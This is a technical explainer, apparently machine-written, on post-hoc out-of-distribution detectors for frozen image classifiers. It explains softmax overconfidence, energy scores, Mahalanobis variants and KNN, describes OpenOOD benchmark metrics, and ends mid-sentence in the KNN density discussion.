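# Out-of-distribution detectors that use a frozen classifier's features: KNN, ViM, NAC and how they compare

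## What a post-hoc detector does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier learns a fixed set of classes from labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, all of them animals or vehicles. A classifier trained on it assigns one of those ten classes to every image, even a photograph of an apple or a mountain. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the "closed-set assumption", which is that developers expect the data a model receives in use to come from the same distribution as its training data, although in practice any kind of input can turn up.

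An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the kind of data the classifier was trained on and its true label is one of the known classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true label is not. The distinction depends on what an image shows, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark most of the field now uses for comparisons, counts even a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier with a dog class. Its standard tests leave out such degraded images, however.

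A post-hoc detector uses values that a trained classifier already produces to score how familiar an input looks. It doesn't change the network, so it is easy to add to an existing model and doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy on its own classes. Some other methods build OOD detection into training, for example by showing the network outlier images and penalising confident answers on them. Three post-hoc detectors, KNN, ViM and NAC, differ mainly in which values they use and compare. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) measures the distance to stored training examples, ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines information from two stages of the network, and NAC (neuron activation coverage) checks the states of individual neurons. All three address weaknesses in the older, simpler approach of relying on the classifier's own confidence.

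### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

The last step of an ordinary classifier is the softmax function, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. There is no option for "none of these", so when a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a picture of a leopard, all the probability is divided among its ten known classes. Most of it may well go to "cat" because of the fur and four legs. A probability of over 90 per cent then means only that cat scored higher than the other nine classes, and it doesn't estimate the chance that the animal is a cat.

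Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that softmax uses an exponential, so small additions to the raw scores can change the output probabilities a great deal. Near-uniform outputs are therefore rare, even on strange inputs. In their experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions on random Gaussian noise and 92% on images of typeface characters. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes.

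*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha$ at which the network gives some class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the input $\alpha x$. This happens because a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) inside each. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, every raw class score changes at a constant rate. Unless the rates coincide, the gap between one score and the rest grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

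The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It does show that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. By contrast, they show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to stored points, return to nearly uniform probabilities far from those points. For photographs, the case against raw confidence rests on observations like those of Hendrycks and Gimpel. They also found that confidence on unfamiliar inputs, though high, still tends to be lower than on familiar ones, so it can be a usable score even when it is misleading as a probability.

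### One image through a frozen ResNet-18

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network of modest size and the usual backbone for CIFAR-10 experiments. Suppose a leopard photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters it. The convolutional layers transform the pixels step by step into 512 feature maps, and the network averages each map down to a single number. These 512 numbers are the penultimate feature, written $h(x)$. The last linear layer multiplies them by a learned weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$:

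$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

The result is a list of ten logits, one raw score per class. Softmax converts logit $f_c(x)$ into the probability

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

and the classifier answers with the class whose probability is highest. Up to this point no detector has done anything. The detector now computes its score $S(x)$ from one or more of these quantities and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the system accepts the input as ID and uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it flags the input as OOD.

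Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$$

The main alternative that needs only the logits is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They borrow the free energy of statistical physics,

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here set to 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detection score is the negative, $S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$. This number always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus the logarithm of the number of classes (about 2.3 for ten classes). In practice it behaves much like a smoothed version of the largest logit.

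A made-up example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose the leopard has a logit of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials sum to about 431.5, so the MSP is 0.935 and the energy score is 6.07. Now suppose a real cat has logits of 11 for cat, 8 for dog and 5 for each of the rest. Every logit is 5 higher, so the differences between classes are the same and the MSP is still 0.935, but the energy score is 11.07. A threshold of 8 on the energy score would separate the two animals, while no threshold on MSP could.

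Liu and colleagues put this in one line of algebra. With $T = 1$,

$$\log S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

On ID inputs the largest logit tends to be high and $E(x)$ tends to be low, so the two terms partly cancel and some of the signal is lost. In their example with real images, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. One pair chosen for illustration proves little about the average case, but it shows a difference that softmax nearly removes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, gives the same reason for trying energy in place of MSP, which is that energy keeps the absolute size of the logits that softmax removes.

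Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives familiar inputs low energy. Training with the cross-entropy loss raises the logit of the correct class on every training image, and since that logit dominates the sum inside $E(x)$, the energy of training data should fall. The argument is suggestive but not a proof, because adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves the loss unchanged. The loss alone therefore does not fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. Whether that level carries useful information in a given network has to be measured.

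A detector also needs a threshold, $\lambda$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the KNN detector, follows the common practice of choosing $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%, scores above it. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs the detector will encounter. At the 95% setting, the detector wrongly rejects the other 5% of ID inputs.

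Papers use different sign conventions for the score. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give higher scores to in-distribution inputs, while Zhang and colleagues give higher scores to OOD inputs. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other. From here on, a higher score means more in-distribution unless stated otherwise.

### What the step from features to logits discards

The energy score uses information in the logits that softmax discards, but it cannot recover information already lost when the final layer reduces 512 features to ten logits. This loss is the starting point for the detector in *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022).

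Take a familiar image with feature $h$ and a second image with feature $h + \delta$. The logits of the second image are

$$W^\top (h + \delta) + b = (W^\top h + b) + W^\top \delta$$

If $W^\top \delta = 0$, the two images have exactly the same logits, and therefore the same predicted class, softmax probabilities, MSP score and energy score, however long $\delta$ is. All such $\delta$ form the null space of $W^\top$. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimension of this space as the feature dimension minus the rank of $W$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rank is at most 10, so the null space has at least 502 of the 512 feature dimensions. Changes within it don't affect any score computed only from the logits. For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions when the network classifies the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

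Outside the null space, the layer can shrink feature differences without erasing them. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that a displacement of length $d$ can change the logits by as little as $d\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of $W$, measures the layer's response in its least sensitive direction. When $\sigma_{\min}$ is small, an OOD image could be far from all training data in feature space and still have almost the same energy as a familiar one.

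These results show that such blind spots exist, but not how often natural photographs fall into them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that deliberately produced extreme cases. Images were changed drastically while the change in their features was confined to the null space. The resulting images looked like nothing in the training set, yet the classifier remained highly confident in its classifications.

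A score that uses features without the matrix $W$ leaves out what the network has learned about telling its classes apart, which $W$ holds. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the features with $W$. Even so, the convolutional layers have already dropped whatever did not help to distinguish the training classes, and a post-hoc detector cannot recover it. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on the original network's features as one of their method's limitations.

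### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Researchers compare detectors by running each one on a set of ID test images and a set of OOD test images and measuring how well its scores separate the two groups. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate (the share of the "positive" group that the detector recognises) against the false positive rate (the share of the other group that it mistakes for positives) across all thresholds. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on how many images each group contains.

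The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel use. For small sets, it can be found by counting pairs. If three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, while the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83.3%. A tied pair would count as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and a score that carries no information gives 50%.

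The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation, such as taking a logarithm, does not change it. Swapping which group is labelled "positive" does not change it either, provided the sign of the scores is also reversed. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that this turns "ID score is greater than OOD score" into "minus the OOD score is greater than minus the ID score", which is the same event with the same probability.

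The second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Unlike the first, it changes meaning depending on which group is treated as positive.

Sun et al. and Liu et al. treat ID inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector keeps 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly keeps. FPR95 has the same meaning in the ViM paper. Zhang et al. treat OOD inputs, the "anomalous" group, as positive, citing machine-learning convention and the paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedents. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags.

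The two conventions give different error rates for the five scores from before. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all of them. To keep all three ID images, the threshold must be no higher than 0.4. This accepts the OOD image at 0.5, which is one of the two OOD images, so the error rate is 50%. To catch both OOD images, the threshold must be just above 0.5. This rejects the ID image at 0.4, which is one of the three ID images, so the error rate is 33%.

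In larger samples the gap can be wide. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors. One of them, with an AUROC of 84.68%, had an error rate of 46.34% by one convention and 80.14% by the other. They also found that some papers never state which group they treat as positive. The FPR95 in the KNN paper and the FPR95 in OpenOOD are different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. The KNN paper's version is closer to how an operator would set up a detector, because its threshold needs only ID data, whereas OpenOOD's needs a sample of the OOD inputs the detector is supposed to find. AUROC can be compared across the two conventions if the test images and the classifier are the same.

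### The CIFAR-10 protocol of OpenOOD v1.5

That condition often wasn't met. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets. Some earlier researchers had also tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for the final test, which inflates the result. OpenOOD v1.5 standardizes the images, the classifier and the tuning procedure. For CIFAR-10, it divides the images as follows.

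| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the official training set |
| ID validation | 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set |
| ID test | the other 9,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set |
| OOD validation | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes kept out of the test |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST; SVHN; Textures; Places365 |

Near-OOD images show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 images do, but of other kinds. They come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes such as apples and bottles, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet collection. CIFAR-100 is an especially close match because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from the same collection, Tiny Images, so their images look alike except for their subjects. A detector therefore cannot succeed on CIFAR-100 by detecting a difference in cameras or in how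 the images were shrunk.

The far-OOD datasets differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level appearance. They are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). Zhang and colleagues expect these datasets to be easier to detect, and observe that most datasets in earlier OOD papers belong in this group. For example, Sun and colleagues used SVHN, Textures, Places365 and two other scene datasets in their main CIFAR-10 comparison.

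Some images in public OOD test sets show classes the classifier was trained on, such as trucks, and a detector that correctly recognised them as familiar would be marked wrong. The protocol therefore removes 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. It also leaves out resized versions of two popular test sets, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because their visible processing artefacts make detection trivial.

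The classifier is a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images, and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and declines along a cosine curve. Zhang and colleagues train the classifier three times independently, and the OpenOOD code repository distributes the three checkpoints. Each post-hoc detector runs on all three, so differences between detectors come from their scores and settings, and classification accuracy is the same for all of them, 95.06% on average. The benchmark reports the mean AUROC over the three runs with its standard deviation, which describes how much the result varies from one trained network to the next. The previous version of OpenOOD used a single run.

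Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in KNN. The protocol tries a list of candidate values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC for separating the 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images from the 1,000 held-out Tiny ImageNet images. These Tiny ImageNet images belong to 20 classes that never appear in the OOD test, but they come from the same collection as one of the near-OOD test sets. "Post-hoc" here rules out retraining the network but allows tuning on a small sample of OOD images.

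In the final test, the detector scores the 9,000 ID images and each of the six OOD sets, which gives one AUROC value for each OOD set per checkpoint. The near-OOD figure is the average of two of these values and the far-OOD figure is the average of the other four, so each dataset has equal weight within its group regardless of size.

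## Mahalanobis distance, which fits a Gaussian to each class

A score computed from the penultimate feature can reflect differences that the last linear layer discards. One such score is the distance from an input's feature to the typical feature of each known class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured this distance while accounting for the spread of the training features. OpenOOD calls the detector MDS, and several later detectors address its weaknesses.

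### Class means and one shared covariance

Setting up the detector takes the training images and their labels. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ images, the mean of the penultimate features is $\mu_c$. The deviations of all $N$ training features from their own class means then go into a single covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

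The detection score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\mathrm{MDS}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose features have only two numbers, and within every class the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, with no correlation. One class has its mean at (0, 0) and another at (0, 4). Input A has the feature (3, 0) and input B has (0, 1.5). Both are nearest to the first class, and B is closer by Euclidean distance, at 1.5 against 3. The squared Mahalanobis distances are $3^2/4 = 2.25$ for A and $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$ for B. B is 3 standard deviations from the mean and A is only 1.5, because features vary much less in B's direction, so the detector treats B as the less familiar input.

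The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. A ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 numbers, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class alone would have no inverse.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model with a result from classical statistics. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities given a feature have exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. The result doesn't imply this, since many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities, but their experiments gave it some support. Assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, the Mahalanobis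 score also separated the two datasets better than Euclidean distance or MSP.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the shared covariance implausible. They trained a digit classifier with a two-dimensional final feature and plotted the features. Each class forms a streak outwards from the origin in its own direction, so one covariance cannot fit them all. A softmax classifier encourages this pattern because its decisions depend largely on a feature's direction.

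### Why the multi-layer version does worse

Lee and colleagues got their best results from a larger version of the detector, which OpenOOD calls MDSEns. At each of several layers $\ell$, it fits class means and a shared covariance and computes a distance score $M_\ell(x)$. Before computing each score, it changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, which increased the separation between ID and OOD images in their tests. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. A logistic regression trained on ID and OOD validation images learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$.

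With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data, the penultimate-layer score alone had an AUROC of 93.92%. Adding the pixel changes raised it to 98.30%, adding the extra layers raised it to 98.37%, and adding both raised it to 99.14%. In the OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues, however, the multi-layer version, MDSEns, does worse than the single-layer MDS. On CIFAR-10, MDSEns has an AUROC of 60.43% for near-OOD data and 73.90% for far-OOD data, against 84.20% and 89.72% for MDS.

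The choice of layer weights is a likely reason. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. When they instead fitted the weights without OOD images, using ID images altered to fool the classifier, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 98.4% to 84.4% for a CIFAR-100 network. Under OpenOOD's tuning rules, one set of weights has to work for all six test sets.

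The test images differ too. Early layers respond mostly to low-level properties such as edges and colours, and Lee and colleagues found that early-layer scores often beat the final one on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The resized copies of those two datasets, which OpenOOD leaves out, have artefacts that early-layer scores can detect. CIFAR-100 lacks these artefacts, so early-layer distances probably add little except noise there, which can mask the useful penultimate score. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is an inference from the test conditions, and confirming it would take an experiment that changes one condition at a time.

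### Relative Mahalanobis subtracts what all classes share

The single-layer detector has a weakness of its own on near-OOD images. Its distance can be written as a sum over the eigenvectors $v_d$ of $\Sigma$, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary:

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \sum_d \frac{\left(v_d^\top (h-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $\lambda_d$ is the variance along direction $d$. Dividing by it gives directions in which features barely vary as much weight as those in which they vary widely.

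*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined this sum for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as OOD. The OOD images were clearly further away in the 120 directions of largest variance. ID and OOD images had similar distances in the remaining directions, which were so numerous that they obscured the difference in the first 120.

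As a rough example, suppose 500 directions carry no information and one does. If the features are Gaussian, the uninformative directions add 500 on average to an image's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32 across images. If an OOD image is displaced by 4 standard deviations in the informative direction, the displacement would be obvious in that direction alone, but it adds only 16 to the squared distance, half the standard deviation of the noise.

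Ren and colleagues proposed Relative Mahalanobis distance, or RMDS. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S_{\mathrm{RMDS}}(x) = -\min_c \left[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\right]$$

In directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and their contributions cancel. Where the class means are far apart, the overall Gaussian is much wider than a single class's Gaussian, so most of the class distance remains. In a simulation where ID and OOD data differed in only one dimension, the AUROC rose from 83.13% to 100%.

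The extent of the cancellation follows from a standard identity:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

Ten class means can vary around their average in at most nine directions, so the second term has a rank of at most 9. Working through the inverses shows that the RMDS score on CIFAR-10 depends on only nine weighted sums of the 512 features. Although RMDS is computed from the features, it therefore ignores changes in about as many feature directions as the logits do. Unlike the energy score, it compares those nine sums with where the training classes lie.

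Discarding the other directions could make far-OOD images harder to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet on SVHN and got an AUROC of 94.05% from principal components 10 to 512 alone, compared with 93.92% from all 512 and 88.09% from the first nine. The later components are almost useless for classification, since a classifier restricted to them was right only 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one using the first nine. A single Gaussian that ignored the classes also reached an AUROC of 93.92%. SVHN's house numbers evidently produce unusual values in directions where ordinary photographs hardly vary, and RMDS removes most of that signal.

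In OpenOOD, RMDS nevertheless improves on MDS for both groups.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet with ResNet-50, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| MDS | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| MDSEns | 60.43 / 73.90 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 49.67 / 67.52 |
| RMDS | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 76.99 / 86.38 |

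These AUROC percentages are lower for plain MDS than for softmax confidence (MSP) in every column. RMDS beats MSP in five of the six, though often narrowly. RMDS also varies less than MDS across the three CIFAR-10 checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points on the near-OOD result, compared with 2.40 for MDS.

The gain depends on the backbone. Ren and colleagues also tested a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network built on attention instead of convolutions, pre-trained on a large dataset. Without further training, plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 84.88% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and RMDS reached 89.73%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 99.87% and RMDS 98.82%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

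### Mahalanobis++ normalises the features first

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many of the remaining failures to the length, or norm, of the feature vector. If a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, the squared norms of its features would lie close to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu_c\|^2$. They found that norms in SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

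The streaks in Kamoi and Kobayashi's plot show why that matters. Suppose one class is centred at (10, 0) and another at (0, 10), each with a variance of 9 along its own streak and 0.25 across it. Averaging the two gives a shared variance of 4.625 in both directions. An input at (10, 3) is 6 of the first class's own standard deviations from its centre, a squared distance of 36. The shared covariance reduces this to $9/4.625 \approx 1.9$, which is typical of a member of the class.

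Mahalanobis++ replaces every feature $h(x)$ with $h(x)/\|h(x)\|_2$ before computing the means, the covariance and the score. The streaks shrink to compact clusters on a circle, or on a sphere in higher dimensions. The input at (10, 3) now stands out because its direction is about 17 degrees from its class's direction, while a typical member's is off by about 3 degrees.

Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes departed from the shared one. Normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B. They also multiplied the features of OOD images by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The unnormalised detector caught every OOD image when their features were doubled, but accepted all of them when the features were halved or set to zero. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss noise and plain-coloured images, which tend to produce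 small features. On 17 simple tests of this kind, the unnormalised detector failed 10 with SwinV2 and the normalised one failed none.

The main comparison covered 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, and measured FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved results for 41 of the models. RMDS++, which is RMDS with normalised features, improved on RMDS for 39 models and lowered the average from 41.8% to 38.9%.

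Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, and their feature norms already varied little. The third was a ResNet-50, whose overall error rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its near-OOD error fell from 75.5% to 65.4%, but its far-OOD error rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. Normalisation discards feature length, which evidently can carry useful information about some far-OOD images.

On CIFAR-10, normalisation raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 86.87% to 91.69%, averaged over the OOD test sets. On the same network, it raised the AUROC of RMDS only from 89.92% to 90.06%.

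### How much the Gaussian assumption matters

Researchers still object that features are not Gaussian. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise feature-based detectors for assumptions about geometry that may fail on some networks, although they include RMDS++ among their baselines. The features were not Gaussian in most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, but a detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, which it can do even with a poor model of the features.

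Ren and colleagues tested a more flexible model on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 by replacing the Gaussians with normalising flows, which are neural networks that can learn distributions of many shapes. This raised the AUROC only from 74.91% to 76.10%. Subtracting the background distance helped more, raising the AUROC to 81.01% with the Gaussians and 78.34% with the flows.

The ImageNet results show that it does matter whether a shared covariance describes every class reasonably well. Plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 25.7% of OOD images with an augreg ViT, whose class variances agreed closely, and 41.6% with SwinV2-B, whose class variances differed more. Normalisation reduced the SwinV2-B figure to 26.7%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance, and reports a rise in average AUROC from 68.78% to 79.83% over four near-OOD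 tests with ResNet-18.

Combining these repairs doesn't always help. Across the 44 ImageNet models, RMDS++ had a higher average error than Mahalanobis++, 38.9% against 34.9%, and the ResNet-50 result shows that normalisation can make detection worse. The spread of feature norms and the agreement between class variances can be checked on training data, without any OOD images. Sun and colleagues rejected normality with a statistical test, and their KNN method avoids assuming it by fitting no distribution.

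## KNN, which measures the distance to stored training features

The KNN detector of Sun and colleagues stores the training features themselves, whereas a Gaussian reduces thousands of them to a mean and a covariance matrix. The detector compares each new input's features with the most similar stored ones. It treats an image with many close neighbours as familiar, whatever shape the classes have. The search doesn't use class labels, which affect the detector only through the training of the backbone.

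### The algorithm

Three steps prepare the detector once the classifier has finished training:

1. Run every training image through the frozen backbone and take its penultimate feature $h(x_i)$.
2. Divide the feature by its length, which gives $z_i = h(x_i)/\|h(x_i)\|_2$.
3. Store the $n$ resulting vectors in a feature bank. For CIFAR-10, the bank holds 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each.

Four more steps score a new input $x$:

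4. Compute its normalised feature $z$ in the same way.
5. Compute the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every vector in the bank and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
6. Take the $k$-th distance, $r_k(z)$. The detection score is its negative, $S_{\mathrm{KNN}}(x) = -r_k(z)$.
7. Accept the input as ID if the score is at least $\lambda$, the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs.

A feature with only two numbers lies on a circle of radius 1 after normalisation, so an angle is enough to specify it. Suppose the bank holds three features from one class, at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and two from another, at 90 and 100 degrees, and $k = 2$. The straight-line distance between two points on the circle separated by an angle $\theta$ is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. A test feature at 15 degrees is 5 degrees from both of its nearest neighbours, so $r_2 = 2\sin 2.5° = 0.087$. A test feature at 50 degrees, between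 the two classes, is 30 degrees from its nearest neighbour and 40 degrees from the next, so $r_2 = 2\sin 20° = 0.684$. With $\lambda = -0.3$, the detector accepts the first input and rejects the second.

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Sorting by distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity, and the detector compares only the directions of features.

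### Why the detector discards feature length

Sun and colleagues found that, in their ImageNet network, ID features were longer than OOD features. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose two images of the same class have features of length 10 that point 70 degrees apart, which makes the distance between them 11.5. An OOD feature of length 2, at right angles to a stored feature of length 10, is only 10.2 away from it, so KNN would rate the OOD image as closer to the training data. Normalising every feature to length 1 changes the distances to 1.15 and 1.41, so the ID image is now closer.

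In the ImageNet experiment, normalisation lowered FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, by 61.05 points to 38.47%. The unnormalised detector must therefore have accepted about 99.5% of OOD images, which is worse than the 95% that random scores would accept at the same threshold.

The size of that gain may be specific to the network, which Sun and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss that compares the directions of features and does little to constrain their length. Müller and Hein also dispute the general claim that OOD features are shorter. They attribute it mostly to experiments with simple networks and very long training. Normalisation removes the effect of length whether the OOD or the in-distribution features are longer.

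### How to choose k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

When $k = 1$, a single odd training image, perhaps one with a wrong label, can make every input near it look familiar. A larger $k$ requires a group of neighbours, but if $k$ exceeds the number of training images in a class, some of the neighbours must come from other classes. On the circle, $k = 4$ causes this failure. The feature at 15 degrees has only three neighbours in its own class, and its fourth is 75 degrees away, at a distance of 1.218. The feature at 50 degrees, which lies between the classes, has its fourth neighbour 50 degrees away, at a distance of 0.845, so the detector now rates it as the more familiar of the two.

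CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 50 neighbours make up 1% of a class. On ImageNet, 1,000 neighbours make up most of a class. The best number of neighbours for ImageNet is close to the limit that the circle example illustrates.

The best $k$ also depends on the size of the bank. Keeping a random 1% of the features to save memory leaves about 10 in a region that held 1,000, so the 10th neighbour in the smaller bank is about as far away as the 1,000th was in the full one. In the ImageNet experiments, the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10 when the bank shrank to 1% of its full size.

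Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone. Sun and colleagues preferred the $k$-th distance because it relates more directly to probability density.

### From distance to density

Normalised features with $m$ numbers lie on the surface of a unit sphere, which has $m-1$ dimensions. A small patch of this surface with radius $r$ has an area of about $c_b r^{m-1}$, where $c_b$ is a constant. The patch around $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ stored features. Dividing the share $k/n$ by the area gives an estimate of the ID density at $z$:

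$$\hat p_{\mathrm{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{n\, c_b\, r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

On the circle, $m = 2$ and the "area" is an arc of length about $2r$. The estimate is $0.4/(2 \times 0.087) \approx 2.3$ at 15 degrees and $0.4/(2 \times 0.684) \approx 0.29$ at 50 degrees.

Since $k$, $n$, $c_b$ and $m$ are the same for every input, sorting inputs by $-r_k$ gives the same order as sorting them by estimated density. The density values themselves mean little in high dimensions because they are so sensitive to distance. With 512-dimensional features, increasing the distance by 1% divides the estimate by about 160.

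Sun and colleagues use the estimate to connect KNN with the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible decision when the true densities are known. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of all test inputs is OOD. The probability that an input with feature $z$ is ID is then

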